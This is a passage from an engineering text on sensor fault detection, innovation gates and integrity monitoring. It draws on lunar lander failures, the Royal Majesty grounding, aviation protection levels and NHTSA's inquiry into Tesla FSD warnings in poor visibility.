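In *Range-Visual-Inertial Odometry*, Delaune, Bayard and Brockers (2021) tested a gate on a six-rotor drone with a camera, inertial sensors and a laser rangefinder. The drone flew 150 metres in a straight line at 2 m/s, 11 metres above the ground. The software predicted each range from the triangles of features described earlier, which it assumed to be flat. The gate discarded any range more than two standard deviations from the prediction.

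During the flight, the beam hit a 7-metre street light, so the measured distance dropped from about 11 metres to about 4. The gate discarded the reading, and the position error stayed below 1 metre on every axis throughout. Without the gate, the speed estimate could also have been wrong, because image motion that implies 2 m/s at 11 metres would imply only 0.7 m/s at 4 metres.

The rangefinder correctly measured the distance to the lamp, and the mistake was assuming that the surface was flat. Discarding the reading was still right, because the lamp was small and the ground soon came back into the beam. A drone moving at 2 m/s passes a half-metre lamp in a quarter of a second, or about six readings from this sensor.

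The gate worked less well against small violations. In a second test, Delaune and colleagues carried the sensors by hand over a row of boxes of different heights. They attribute some of the resulting heading error to steps in height that were too small for the gate to detect.

### The loss of HAKUTO-R Mission 1

The Tokyo company ispace tried to land its first spacecraft, HAKUTO-R Mission 1, on the Moon on 26 April 2023, Japanese time. The company's *Landing Anomaly Identified for Future Mission Improvements* (2023), published a month later, describes what went wrong.

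The lander began its descent at 00:40 from an altitude of about 100 kilometres. Its software calculated the altitude from inertial sensors and compared the result with readings from a laser rangefinder. According to SpaceNews, the two values had converged before the lander reached Atlas Crater, which contained the landing site.

At the crater's rim, the ground dropped by about 3 kilometres and the measured altitude rose by the same amount. The rangefinder was right, but its reading differed from the software's estimate by more than the software allowed. The software classed the sensor as faulty and rejected its altitude readings from then on.

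The lander completed its planned braking and was upright and moving at less than 1 m/s when its estimated altitude reached zero, but it was actually about 5 kilometres above the surface. It kept descending at about 1 m/s, which would have taken 83 minutes to bring it to the ground, until it ran out of propellant and fell. A free fall from 5 kilometres in lunar gravity lasts 79 seconds and ends at 127 m/s, which agrees with the impact speed of more than 100 m/s that SpaceNews reported. Mehta, in *Moon Monday #129*, estimated from orbital images that the lander hit the ground about 6.7 kilometres from its target.

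The public accounts do not explain why the final error was 5 kilometres when the step at the rim was only 3. Drift in the inertial estimate or further changes in the terrain could have caused the difference.

ispace deliberately chose the rule that blocked the rangefinder. Ryo Ujiie, its chief technology officer, told reporters that the rule was meant "to make our control system more robust against a sensor hardware failure". The company's oversight was in its testing. The mission was originally to land in Lacus Somniorum, a lava plain with few craters. After the critical design review in February 2021, ispace moved the site to maximize the benefit to itself and its payload customers, Ujiie said. According to Mehta's account of the same briefing, ispace had tested the earlier site extensively but settled on the new one only a month before the launch in December 2022.

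ispace concluded that its simulations had not adequately included the terrain along the route. The route matters as much as the destination, because a lander can cross a cliff on its way to a perfectly flat site. The American company Draper had developed the software, but ispace accepted the blame and traced the failure to the requirements it had set.

### A gate that never reopens

ispace has not published the limit its software used, so the following numbers are only an illustration. Suppose the standard deviation of the innovation, √(P⁻ + R), was 200 metres. A gap of 3 kilometres is then 15 standard deviations, and d² is 225, far above a limit of 9. If the filter's model were correct and its errors normal, the chance of such a gap would be about 1 in 10⁵⁰. Something in the model must therefore be wrong, but the calculation gives no indication of whether it is the sensor, the terrain or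 the estimate.

When a filter discards a reading, it keeps its prediction, and its estimated uncertainty grows with every cycle. This widens the gate, so in principle the filter can recover without help. A gate set at three standard deviations would accept a 3-kilometre gap between reading and prediction only after the estimated uncertainty had grown from 200 metres to 1,000. If an assumed accelerometer error of 0.001 m/s² were the only source of growth, this would take about 23 minutes, over a third of the time planned for the whole descent.

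ispace's software blocked the sensor permanently, so a wider gate would not have helped. After that, the inertial sensors were its only source of altitude, and they cannot measure the distance to the ground. The same accelerations would produce the same readings 5 kilometres up or just above the surface. The rangefinder could have revealed the error, but the software ignored it because it disagreed with the very estimate that was wrong. Under a rule that treats the estimate as the standard, every further reading that was 3 kilometres too high would only have confirmed that the sensor had failed.

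Another sign was that the lander did not touch the ground, as it should have done almost at once if it was descending at 1 m/s from an altitude of zero. Software could treat the missing contact as proof that the altitude is wrong, but it would have to act quickly. To hold a steady speed against lunar gravity, the engine must supply 1.62 m/s of velocity change every second. In 80 seconds, that uses about as much propellant as the minimum needed to stop a fall from 5 kilometres.

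### Two explanations for one number

Bishop, Crain and colleagues, in *An Inertial Dual-State State Estimator for Precision Planetary Landing with Hazard Detection*, write out what goes into an altimeter's innovation. Their filter flew on Morpheus, a NASA test lander that made 15 free flights. To a close approximation, the innovation is

a − g + b + n

where a is the error in the estimated altitude, g the error in the assumed height of the ground, b the error in the estimated sensor bias, and n random noise. (Each error is the true value minus the estimated one.) An innovation of 3,000 metres could mean that the lander is 3 kilometres higher than estimated, that the ground is 3 kilometres lower, or that the sensor reads 3 kilometres too high.

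The dilemma follows in four steps.

1. The gate tests only the size of the innovation relative to its expected size.
2. A faulty sensor and an unexpected drop in the ground can both produce the same large innovation.
3. If the ground has dropped, the software needs the new reading to land safely. If the sensor has failed, using the reading could destroy the lander.
4. A rule that depends only on the size of the innovation gives the same response in both cases, so in one of them the response is wrong.

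Changing the limit does not help. At 20 standard deviations, the gate would have accepted the correct reading over Atlas Crater, but it would also accept a faulty reading that was off by 3 kilometres. If most of the 200 metres of uncertainty came from the prediction, one such reading would shift the estimated altitude by nearly 3 kilometres.

A gentler option is to assign the terrain an uncertainty of 1,000 metres. If the prediction has an uncertainty of 200 metres, the gap becomes 2.9 standard deviations and passes a gate set at three. The gain falls to 0.04, so a single bad reading moves the estimate by only 115 metres. But good readings then have just as little influence, which is a serious drawback near the ground.

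Step 2 is true of a single reading, but a series of readings contains more information. There are also more than two possible explanations. *Kalman Filtering with Uncertain and Asynchronous Measurement Epochs* points out that a gate can discard an accurate measurement because it arrives late. On a lander descending at 100 m/s, a two-second delay looks like a 200-metre error. The street light also complicates step 3, because the sensor was right and the surface was unexpected, yet the software was still right to ignore the reading. The important question was how long the change would last.

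Prior knowledge can distinguish a faulty sensor from unexpected terrain when the innovation cannot. Suppose the rangefinder has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing with a large jump during the descent. Over a plain, the chance of meeting a 3-kilometre cliff might be 1 in a million, so a sudden jump is a thousand times more likely to come from the sensor than from the terrain. On a route across the rim of Atlas Crater, the cliff is certain, so the jump is a thousand times more likely to come from the terrain. ispace's rule was therefore reasonable for Lacus Somniorum but not for the new route.

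Sensors do fail. Resilience, the lander on ispace's second mission, crashed on 6 June 2025, and ispace (2025) traced the loss to the rangefinder hardware. Sookdeo (2025), in *Japan's ispace blames 'hard landing' on moon on Laser Range Finder*, reports that the instrument produced its first valid altitude less than half a mile (800 metres) above the surface, too late for the lander to slow down. According to Payload's *ispace blames faulty hardware for failed lunar landing*, the last telemetry showed the lander at a height of 193 metres, moving at 42 m/s. Stopping in that distance would have taken a net deceleration of 4.6 m/s², almost three times lunar gravity.

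ispace lost its first lander after the software rejected readings from a working rangefinder, and its second, Resilience, after the rangefinder failed, so designers cannot simply assume that the sensor is right. On Resilience the readings were missing, and no choice of gate would have supplied them. The company found no fault in the guidance software and, according to *Hardware Failure Doomed ispace's Mission 2* (2025), said the fixes made after the first mission had worked. Resilience carried a different model of rangefinder because the supplier had discontinued the first one, according to jatan.space. ispace thinks the instrument most likely deteriorated in flight or never performed as well as expected.

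### Ways to tell the explanations apart

A second independent sensor is the most direct remedy. If each of two altimeters has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a large fault and the faults are independent, the chance that both fail is 1 in a million, and the chance that both err by the same amount is lower still. If both showed a 3-kilometre rise, that would therefore be strong evidence that the ground had dropped. If only one shows it, the software can use the altimeter that agrees with the inertial estimate. Satellite navigation receivers apply a similar consistency test to redundant signals.

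The benefit of a second altimeter depends on whether it fails independently of the first. Two identical lasers might both give poor readings over the same dark or steep surface, so pairing a laser with a radar is safer. A second altimeter also cannot show how long a change in height will last. Over a street light, both altimeters would correctly measure the distance to its top, but their agreement would not show whether the change was brief.

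Re-admitting readings after repeated agreement needs no extra hardware, because the software just keeps comparing the discarded readings with one another and with the motion measured by the inertial sensors. Suppose a lander is descending at 50 m/s over a level crater floor and its rangefinder delivers five readings a second. Over ten seconds, its 50 readings should fall by 500 metres. A stuck sensor would repeat one value, and a noisy sensor's readings would scatter. Readings that stay 3 kilometres above the prediction while falling at the right rate suggest that the sensor works and the ground has changed. Re-admission would also have handled the street light correctly, since the lamp was gone long before ten seconds had passed.

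This test can still misclassify a fault as terrain if the fault adds a constant distance to every reading. It also takes time. A lander descending at 50 m/s drops 500 metres during a ten-second wait, so it can wait at a height of 5 kilometres but not at 400 metres.

Human controllers can re-admit a sensor too. NASA's *Navigation Filter Design Best Practices* (2020) recommends commands that override the gate, and a way to reset the covariance matrix without changing the estimate. In the illustration, resetting the altitude uncertainty to 5 kilometres would reduce the gap to 0.6 standard deviations and give the rangefinder nearly all the weight. A signal to the Moon and back takes under three seconds, so controllers could act during a lunar descent, though not during a descent to Mars. They would need to recognize the problem first, and ispace's accounts mention no override or reset command.

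The software can postpone the decision by running two filters, one that accepts the new altitude and one that treats the sensor as faulty, until later measurements favour one of them. NASA recommends a simple, related safeguard, a backup record of position and velocity that no measurement has altered since the start, from which operators can restart the filter. Running two filters prevents a permanent mistake, but the software still needs evidence to choose between them. The engine also has to follow one estimate in the meantime, and a lander that hovers while it waits burns propellant.

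Terrain maps address the cause of the innovation over Atlas Crater. If the software had subtracted the mapped height of the ground, it would have predicted the rise in measured altitude at the rim. Mehta notes that ispace already used real terrain data in its simulations.

A map helps only if the lander's position estimate is accurate. If a lander crosses a 3-kilometre cliff at 200 m/s with a position error of 1 kilometre along its track, the predicted step comes five seconds early or late. For those five seconds the innovation is 3 kilometres, just as it would be without a map. Software that rejects readings only temporarily would recover, but software that blocks the sensor permanently could still lose the lander. Software with a map therefore also needs a way to re-admit a sensor it has rejected.

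### Athena: when the map was the weak side

A stored map also contains assumptions about the surroundings, such as how a crater will look to the camera. The Houston company Intuitive Machines had trouble with such assumptions on its second lander, Athena. The lander came down about 160 kilometres from the Moon's south pole on 6 March 2025 and fell onto its side. Its solar panels could not collect enough sunlight in that position, and it operated for only about 12 hours.

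In *Here's why the private Athena lunar lander toppled over on the moon*, Wall (2025) reports the three causes that chief executive Steve Altemus gave in May. The laser altimeter's signal was noisy and distorted in the final phase of the descent, so its altitude readings were inaccurate. Low sunlight cast long shadows, which made precise landing harder. The stored crater images, which NASA's Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter had taken from an altitude of 100 kilometres, did not accurately show how the craters would look from lower down in polar light.

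Shadows affect crater recognition because a camera sees a crater largely as a pattern of light and dark. With the Sun 45 degrees above the horizon, a 10-metre rim casts a 10-metre shadow on level ground. At 5 degrees, the shadow is 114 metres long and can cover neighbouring craters completely. Shadows also move with the Sun, so an accurate picture from another date may be a poor match.

Over Atlas Crater, a map could have confirmed that the rangefinder was right. On Athena, however, map-based navigation and the altimeter were both unreliable, so neither could reliably check the other. Altemus did not say how much each problem contributed to the accident or whether the software wrongly rejected any measurements. Athena is therefore evidence that map-based navigation can be unreliable, but not that an innovation gate caused the accident.

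Intuitive Machines plans to equip its next lander, IM-3, with redundant altimeters of different types, a sensor that measures speed over the surface without depending on light, and a larger crater database. The company had reason to distrust a single altimeter even before Athena. *IM-2's Imperfect Landing Due to Altimeter Interference, South Pole Lighting Conditions* (2025) notes that its first lander also had a laser altimeter problem in February 2024, hit the surface too fast and broke a leg.

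ispace is choosing its landing sensors again and expanding its tests, at an estimated cost of up to 1.5 billion yen for its next two missions. *Private Japanese moon lander crashed due to laser errors, ispace says* adds that both landers will carry further vision-based sensors. Cameras would provide the independent check that the first lander lacked, but they would also bring a dependence on light and on recognizable ground.

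Neither company has yet tried its changes in a landing. IM-3 had not flown by mid-November 2026, according to Jspace News' *Intuitive Machines revenue rises to $269 million in Q3* (2026), and Astrospace.it's *La missione IM* gives 2027 as the new date. ispace also planned its next two launches for 2027 when it published its analysis in June 2025. IM-3 will test the additional altimeters, but not the crater database in polar light, because it is going to Reiner Gamma, near the equator.

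## Integrity: warning the user before a wrong estimate does harm

A lander has to act on its best estimate even when it is doubtful. The crew of a ship or aircraft, or the driver of a car, can usually take over if they learn in time that the automatic system has gone wrong. Integrity is the trust that users can place in an estimate, including the system's ability to warn them in time when they should not use it.

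### Fail-silent components and silent failures

The terms "fail-silent" and "silent failure" have nearly opposite meanings. A fail-silent component stops giving output when it detects a fault in itself. Designers often want this, because other equipment can easily detect missing data and switch to a spare. After a silent failure, the data keep coming, so nothing prompts the receiving equipment to switch.

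Fail-silent behaviour is safe only where the machine can do without the component's output for a while. An autopilot on the open sea can sound an alarm and hold its course, but Ingenuity could not stay upright for long without an estimate of its own motion. A component also goes silent only when it detects a fault, and a working camera above bare sand has no internal fault to detect.

A backup can hide the failure of a fail-silent component by replacing the missing output with a poorer one that looks the same. This happened on a cruise ship in 1995.

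### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

On 10 June 1995 the passenger ship Royal Majesty, bound from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board, ran onto a shoal about 10 nautical miles east of Nantucket Island. Its officers thought it was in the shipping lanes, about 17 nautical miles (31 km) away. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the voyage in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

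The antenna cable for the ship's GPS receiver ran openly through an area where people sometimes walked. About 52 minutes after departure, the cable's connection came apart enough to interrupt the signal. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, as designed, and calculated the position from the ship's compass and speed log. These instruments do not measure sideways drift from wind and current. The autopilot used the calculated position to follow the planned route, while wind and sea from the east-northeast pushed the ship off its track by an average of half a nautical mile every hour.

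By the NTSB's count, the crew failed to notice for more than 34 hours. Several warnings could have alerted them.

- The receiver chirped for one second when it lost the satellites, but it was in the chart room behind the bridge. It also had a switch for an external alarm, which the installer had not connected.
- The letters DR (dead reckoning) and SOL (no satellite solution) stayed on the receiver's small screen. The officers knew what the letters meant, but apparently read the coordinates beside them without noticing.
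- The receiver marked every position it sent as invalid, but the autopilot did not check the mark.
- An alarm in the autopilot compared the receiver's position with one that the autopilot calculated by dead reckoning, and would have sounded if they differed by more than 200 metres. After the switch, both positions came from the same compass and speed log, so they agreed all the way to the shoal.

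The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1997) to Raytheon, the receiver's maker, attributes the unread mark to conflicting assumptions at two companies. The industry's data format had no code for a receiver working by dead reckoning, so Raytheon let the device keep identifying itself as a GPS receiver and marked its data as invalid. STN Atlas, which made the autopilot, expected a failed GPS receiver to send blank fields or an unchanging position, and an unchanging position would have set off the alarm. The autopilot thus depended on the receiver being more or less fail-silent. The NTSB concluded that STN Atlas should have programmed the autopilot to read the mark.

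Comparing the position with an independent source would have revealed the drift. The ship also carried a receiver for Loran-C, a radio system based on land stations, which showed the correct position when the ship ran aground. Near Bermuda, the officers expected the two systems to differ by up to a nautical mile. At half a nautical mile per hour, the drift would have passed twice that limit after about four hours, leaving about 30 hours to correct the course. The chief officer testified that he compared the two receivers twice on the last afternoon and found them about a nautical mile apart. If the drift was steady, they should have been about 14 nautical miles apart by then. The NTSB concluded that nobody had deliberately cross-checked them during the voyage.

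The crew's other checks mostly depended on GPS. The officers plotted the ship's position every hour, but took the coordinates from the receiver. The chief officer accepted a radar echo as the buoy at the entrance to the lanes because it appeared when and where he expected it. It was probably a different buoy, marking a wreck about 17 nautical miles to the west. The second officer told the master that he had seen the next buoy when he had not, because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". He also took no action when lookouts reported red lights, and then blue and white water ahead. The depth alarm would have sounded perhaps 40 minutes before the grounding if the crew had not left it at its harbour setting of zero.

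The receiver detected its loss of signal at once and reported it in four ways, so its failure was silent only for the autopilot and the crew. Whether a failure is silent therefore depends on who receives the warning as well as on what the sensor detects. The NTSB recommended an alarm that keeps sounding until someone turns it off. In another letter that year, the NTSB (1997) noted the safety benefits of redundant position receivers.

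### Alert limits and protection levels

Satellite navigation for aircraft has a more exact way to decide when to warn the crew. It uses four quantities.

- The alert limit is the largest position error that an operation can safely tolerate.
- The protection level is a bound on the current error, which the receiver keeps recalculating. The true error should exceed it only with a very small, specified probability.
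- The time to alert is the longest delay allowed between the error passing the alert limit and the warning reaching the crew.
- The integrity risk is the probability that the error passes the alert limit and no warning arrives within the time to alert.

International civil aviation standards tighten the limits as an aircraft gets closer to the ground.

| Phase of flight | Horizontal alert limit | Vertical alert limit | Time to alert | Integrity risk |
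|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over the ocean | 7.4 km | None | 5 minutes | 1 in 10 million per hour |
| Near the airport | 1.85 km | None | 15 seconds | 1 in 10 million per hour |
| Approach without vertical guidance | 556 m | None | 10 seconds | 1 in 10 million per hour |
| Category I precision approach | 40 m | 10 to 35 m | 6 seconds | 2 in 10 million per approach |

A receiver cannot measure its own error, so it compares the protection level with the alert limit. Suppose the alert limit is 40 metres and the position is off by 3 metres. If the protection level is 25 metres, the crew can use the position. If it is 55 metres, the receiver warns them not to, even though the position is accurate. The dangerous case is a protection level of 25 metres with an error of 60 metres, because the crew gets no warning that the position is badly wrong.

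A protection level describes much rarer errors than a Kalman filter's stated uncertainty, which gives the typical error size. If errors follow a normal distribution, only one in 10 million is larger than 5.3 standard deviations. Real errors may be that large far more often, but ordinary testing would be unlikely to reveal this, because a risk of 2 in 10 million per approach means one expected failure in 5 million approaches. Engineers therefore calculate the protection level from a wider distribution than the one they measured.

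### Three altimeters and one bad reading

Receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM) lets a satellite receiver check its signals without outside help. A position fix needs at least four satellites, because the receiver must determine three coordinates and its own clock error. With a fifth satellite, the receiver can detect that one of the signals is wrong, and with a sixth it can usually identify which one.

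The principle is easier to follow with a single unknown. Suppose an aircraft at a height of 100 metres has three altimeters, each with a typical error of 1 metre, and they read 101, 99 and 100 metres.

1. Average the readings, which gives 100.
2. Subtract the average from each reading to get the residuals, which are 1, −1 and 0.
3. Square the residuals, add them up, and divide by the noise variance. The result is 2.
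4. Raise an alarm if the result exceeds a threshold T. Three readings and one unknown leave two independent residuals, so noise alone exceeds T with a probability of e^(−T/2). A threshold of 23 gives one false alarm in about 100,000 tests.

If the third altimeter fails and reads 112, the average becomes 104, the residuals are −3, −5 and 8, and the test result is 98, far above the threshold. The software can also identify the faulty altimeter by leaving out one reading at a time. Without the third reading, the remaining two differ by 2 metres. Without the first they differ by 13 metres, and without the second by 11.

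Now suppose all three altimeters read 12 metres too high. The readings are 113, 111 and 112, and the average is 112. The residuals are still 1, −1 and 0, so the test result is still 2. A small change in the weather could cause this shift in pressure altimeters, because a pressure drop of 1.5 hectopascals near sea level looks like a climb of about 12 metres.

The test also yields a protection level. A fault of b metres in one altimeter moves the average by b/3 and, without noise, adds 2b²/3 to the test result. Small faults usually cause no alarm, but they barely move the average. With a threshold of 23, the test misses a fault of 9.6 metres about one time in a thousand, and that fault moves the average by 3.2 metres. The test misses larger faults less often, so the protection level is 3.2 metres plus an allowance for noise in the average.

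If an altimeter fault occurs once in 10,000 hours of flight, and the test misses it one time in a thousand, the integrity risk is 1 in 10 million per hour. This calculation assumes that only one altimeter fails at a time. With the shared shift, the error would be 12 metres but the protection level would still be 3.2 metres. Satellite receivers have the same weakness when an attacker transmits counterfeit signals that are all consistent with the same false position.

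The position alarm on the Royal Majesty was a consistency test with the same flaw.

### Bounds for cameras and laser scanners

Robotics researchers have also tried to calculate protection levels for cameras and laser scanners. One approach uses mapped landmarks, such as lamp posts and the corners of buildings, in place of satellites. The software predicts where each landmark should appear, tests the residuals, and calculates how large the position error could be without triggering an alarm. Another approach trains a neural network on images taken at known positions to predict the distribution of the position error, then sets the protection level far out in the tail of that distribution.

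Such methods work best when the surroundings visibly lack information. As features disappear, the protection level grows and passes the alert limit before the estimate becomes useless. On Ingenuity's last flight, a protection level for sideways speed would probably have passed the landing limit of 0.5 m/s soon after the features ran out. These methods have more trouble when features are plentiful but wrong, such as those from a shadow or the noisy surface of a smooth tunnel.

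Landmarks also lack the identity codes that satellites transmit, and one lamp post looks much like the next. Suppose identical posts stand every 2 metres along a road. The software matches an observation with the wrong post if its predicted position is off by more than 1 metre. If the prediction error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 20 cm, this happens about 6 times in 10 million. At 30 cm it happens about 9 times in 10,000, roughly 1,500 times as often. The accuracy of the calculated risk therefore depends heavily on whether the stated uncertainty is right.

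The estimators that Rønning and colleagues tested were far too overconfident for this purpose. If errors follow a normal distribution, they should exceed 5.3 times the stated error only about once in 10 million cases. For FAST-LIO2, which had a stated error of 0.7 mm, this gives a protection level of less than 4 mm. The actual error was about 6 cm, so it would exceed the protection level almost all the time.

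The assumption of one fault at a time is also unrealistic for cameras. If a camera tracks 100 points and each has an independent 5 percent chance of being badly wrong, 96 percent of images will have two or more bad points. Methods that allow for several faults must consider many combinations of bad points, and their bounds become wider.

Cars need tighter bounds on position error than aircraft do. A car 1.9 metres wide in the middle of a 3.6-metre lane has 85 cm on either side, so its sideways alert limit must be smaller than that. An aircraft on a precision approach has a horizontal alert limit of 40 metres.

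### The investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver supervises, has a different kind of integrity monitor. Since 2021 it has included degradation detection, software meant to detect when the cameras' view is too poor and to warn the driver. Tesla introduced it while switching from cameras and radar to cameras alone, a choice that remains disputed.

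The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, opened investigation PE24031 on 17 October 2024, covering about 2.4 million vehicles. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one, a Tesla struck and killed a pedestrian, and another involved a reported injury.

On 18 March 2026 the agency upgraded it to an engineering analysis, EA26002. The opening summary, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, still with one death. NHTSA also planned to examine six more recent incidents that might be related. The agency, which in 2024 had asked whether FSD reacted properly to poor visibility, was now asking whether the software detected its degraded state and warned the driver.

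NHTSA found that in the crashes it had reviewed, FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar surroundings, and in each of these FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. These findings are preliminary, and NHTSA has not ruled that the cars have a defect.

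Tesla began developing an update to the detector on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. The crash had happened seven months earlier, on 28 November 2023. According to Tesla's analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had already had it, which does not mean it would have prevented them. When NHTSA opened the new phase, it did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

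Tesla also stated publicly that a technique called direct photon counting eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras. NHTSA reviewed the claim during the first phase, and in July 2026 it asked for the technical description and test results. Even if the technique works as Tesla described, it addresses glare, but several crashes may have had other causes. Fog and dust scatter light before it reaches the camera, so better processing can recover only part of the lost detail.

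The number of crashes is uncertain. Tesla told NHTSA that it could not identify and analyse all FSD crashes uniformly because of limits in its internal data and labelling. The agency believes this could have led to under-reporting in parts of the period. Silent failures are especially easy to miss in such records. If the software never detected poor visibility before a crash, a search for visibility warnings will not find that crash, and someone has to recognize the fog or glare in the video.

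NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent to Tesla on 2 July 2026, contains 24 requests. NHTSA asked which conditions the software cannot recognize, how the alerts had changed, and how often the detector was right and wrong. It wrote that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for intervening. It also asked Tesla to assess its own public statements, including one by its chief executive, Elon Musk, that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". Musk was replying to a post about FSD's trouble with fog, rain and direct sunlight. Drivers who believe this statement have less reason to check the road when no alert appears, much as the Royal Majesty's officers relied on an alarm that did not sound.

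Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave the company until 23 September to complete eight of them, including those on individual crashes, alerts and false detections. None of the answers appears to be public. Tesla has also kept earlier material confidential. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records a response with no public version, and Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026) concerns data on eight incidents.

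In early December 2026 the engineering analysis still appeared to be open, with no public decision to close it or seek a recall. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* reported in March that NHTSA typically completes such an analysis within 18 months, which would mean by September 2027.

### How much warning a driver needs

An alert immediately before a crash has almost no value. If a car is driving at 25 m/s (90 km/h) in fog and a stationary vehicle becomes visible at 60 metres, the car reaches it in 2.4 seconds.

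The driver needs much of that distance to brake. At a deceleration of 7 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road, a car travelling at speed v needs v²/14 metres to stop. From 25 m/s that is 44.6 metres, which leaves 15.4 metres, or 0.6 seconds, before the brakes must take effect. In that time the software must detect the problem and alert the driver, who must notice the alert, understand it and react.

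| Delay before braking | Impact speed from 25 m/s | Highest speed from which the car can stop in 60 m |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 s | 0 | 25 m/s (90 km/h) |
| 1.5 s | 17.6 m/s (63 km/h) | 20.3 m/s (73 km/h) |
| 2.0 s | 22.0 m/s (79 km/h) | 18.2 m/s (66 km/h) |
| 2.4 s | 25.0 m/s (90 km/h) | 16.7 m/s (60 km/h) |

A stationary vehicle is the hardest case. If the vehicle ahead is moving at 15 m/s, the gap closes at only 10 m/s and the driver has 6 seconds. Braking takes longer on a wet road.

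A warning triggered by an obstacle therefore comes too late at this speed. The detector has to react to the fog before anything appears in it, so that the driver can slow down or take over while the road is still clear. In the six seconds that aviation allows for a warning on a precision approach, the car would travel 150 metres into the fog.

NHTSA asked Tesla to break the alert's delay into how long the software takes to recognize an obscurity after it comes into view, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how long after the alert FSD switches itself off. Each delay would need a different correction. Slow recognition is a problem with the detector, whereas a long wait between recognition and alert suggests that the warning threshold is too high.

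If the software waits for several poor images in a row, it avoids warning the driver about a single flash of sunlight between trees. But at 25 m/s, the vehicle travels 12.5 metres during a half-second wait, which is almost all of the margin in the example.

### False alarms

A more sensitive detector could warn earlier but would raise more false alarms. Because poor visibility is rare, false alarms can make up a large share of the warnings even when the detector is accurate.

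Suppose visibility is degraded for 0.5 percent of driving time. A detector checks once a minute, recognizes 99 percent of degraded minutes, and raises a false alarm in 1 percent of clear ones. In 100,000 minutes of driving, 500 are degraded and 99,500 are clear. The detector gives 495 correct alarms, misses five degraded minutes, and gives 995 false alarms. Only about a third of its 1,490 alarms are correct.

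A driver would get a false alarm roughly every 100 minutes and might soon stop taking alarms seriously. A designer could raise the threshold. If this cut false alarms to 0.1 percent of clear minutes but lowered the detection rate to 90 percent, 82 percent of the alarms would be correct, but the detector would miss 50 degraded minutes instead of five.

Requiring two alarms in a row from more frequent checks would probably reduce false alarms less than it would if errors in successive checks were independent. With independent errors, the false-alarm rate would fall from 1 percent to 0.01 percent, while the detection rate would fall only to 98 percent. But successive images are very similar, so whatever causes an error in one, such as a pale wall or a low sun, will probably cause an error in the next.

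Outside information helps more. On a foggy morning when 20 percent of the driving is in poor visibility, 96 percent of the original detector's alarms are correct. A car could therefore use weather reports, or alerts from cars further ahead, to lower the detector's threshold on such days and raise it in clear weather. Similarly, knowledge of the lander's route at Atlas Crater changed the most likely explanation for a sudden jump.

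Making the alert milder is another compromise, since drivers can tolerate more false alarms if each one bothers them less. In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA asked for the reasons and for any tests of how the change affected drivers' ability to respond. It also asked about every update since April 2023 that was meant to reduce false detections and unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and whether those updates made the detector miss more real cases. Tesla's reasons are not public. A quiet alert can go unread, like the small letters on the Royal Majesty's receiver, which were correct for the whole voyage.

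### What nine crashes cannot show

The nine crashes are good evidence that FSD can enter poor visibility without a useful warning. They do not show how often this happens, or whether FSD is more dangerous in fog than a human driver. That would require knowing how far people drove with FSD in such conditions, and how often comparable drivers crashed without it.

If Teslas with FSD switched on had covered 10 million miles in poor visibility, nine crashes would be a rate of 0.9 per million miles. If they had covered a billion, the rate would be 0.009. Even if we knew the distance, chance alone would leave the rate quite uncertain. If nine is a complete count of independent crashes, the long-run average number of crashes for the same amount of driving could plausibly be anywhere from about four to 17.

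Crash records also leave out most of the detector's successes. When an alert comes in time and the driver slows down, there is no crash to report. The nine cases therefore cannot show what share of dangerous situations the detector catches, or how many drivers noticed the fog themselves and took over without an alert.

Tesla's published safety statistics are unlikely to settle the matter. In June 2026 the Office of Senator Markey (2026), citing a Reuters investigation, told NHTSA that the analysis behind Tesla's claims that FSD is far safer than human driving was weak and misleading. Even a sound overall crash rate would not settle it, because it would combine a little driving in fog with a great deal in clear weather.

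NHTSA has asked Tesla for the miles driven each month since July 2024, separated by vehicle model and by whether FSD, another assistance mode or the driver was in control. The agency could use those figures to calculate a rate for each mode. It did not ask Tesla to separate the miles by visibility, so it would need another source, such as weather records matched to the cars' routes, to calculate a rate for fog, glare or dust.

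## Out-of-distribution detection in learned perception

Many machines use trained neural networks to find objects, estimate distances or match features in camera images. A network learns from examples, so its output may be wrong when an input is out-of-distribution, meaning that it comes from conditions the training data did not represent. Engineers often add a monitor that tries to recognize such inputs while the machine is running. The monitor protects against unusual images, but an image can look ordinary and still lack the information the machine needs.

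### Unfamiliar and uninformative inputs

Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, note that researchers have no agreed definition of "out-of-distribution". They describe several ways conditions can shift. The inputs change when a drone trained on daytime images flies at night. How often "pedestrian" is the correct answer changes when a pedestrian detector moves to a country with more people on the streets. The relation between input and output changes when worn actuators make a drone respond differently to the same command.

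Degeneracy is a different problem because it depends on the surroundings and the sensing method. A smooth tunnel leaves forward motion undetermined no matter how many tunnels the training data included. A hardware fault such as a cracked lens may produce unfamiliar images, but the remedy is to repair the hardware. In a deliberate attack, someone chooses an input to cause a wrong output, and may change the image too little for it to look unusual.

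An image can be familiar or unfamiliar, and it can contain enough information for the task or too little. For a network that measures motion over the ground, the four combinations might look like this:

| | Informative | Uninformative |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Gravel, after training on gravel | Smooth sand, after training on smooth sand |
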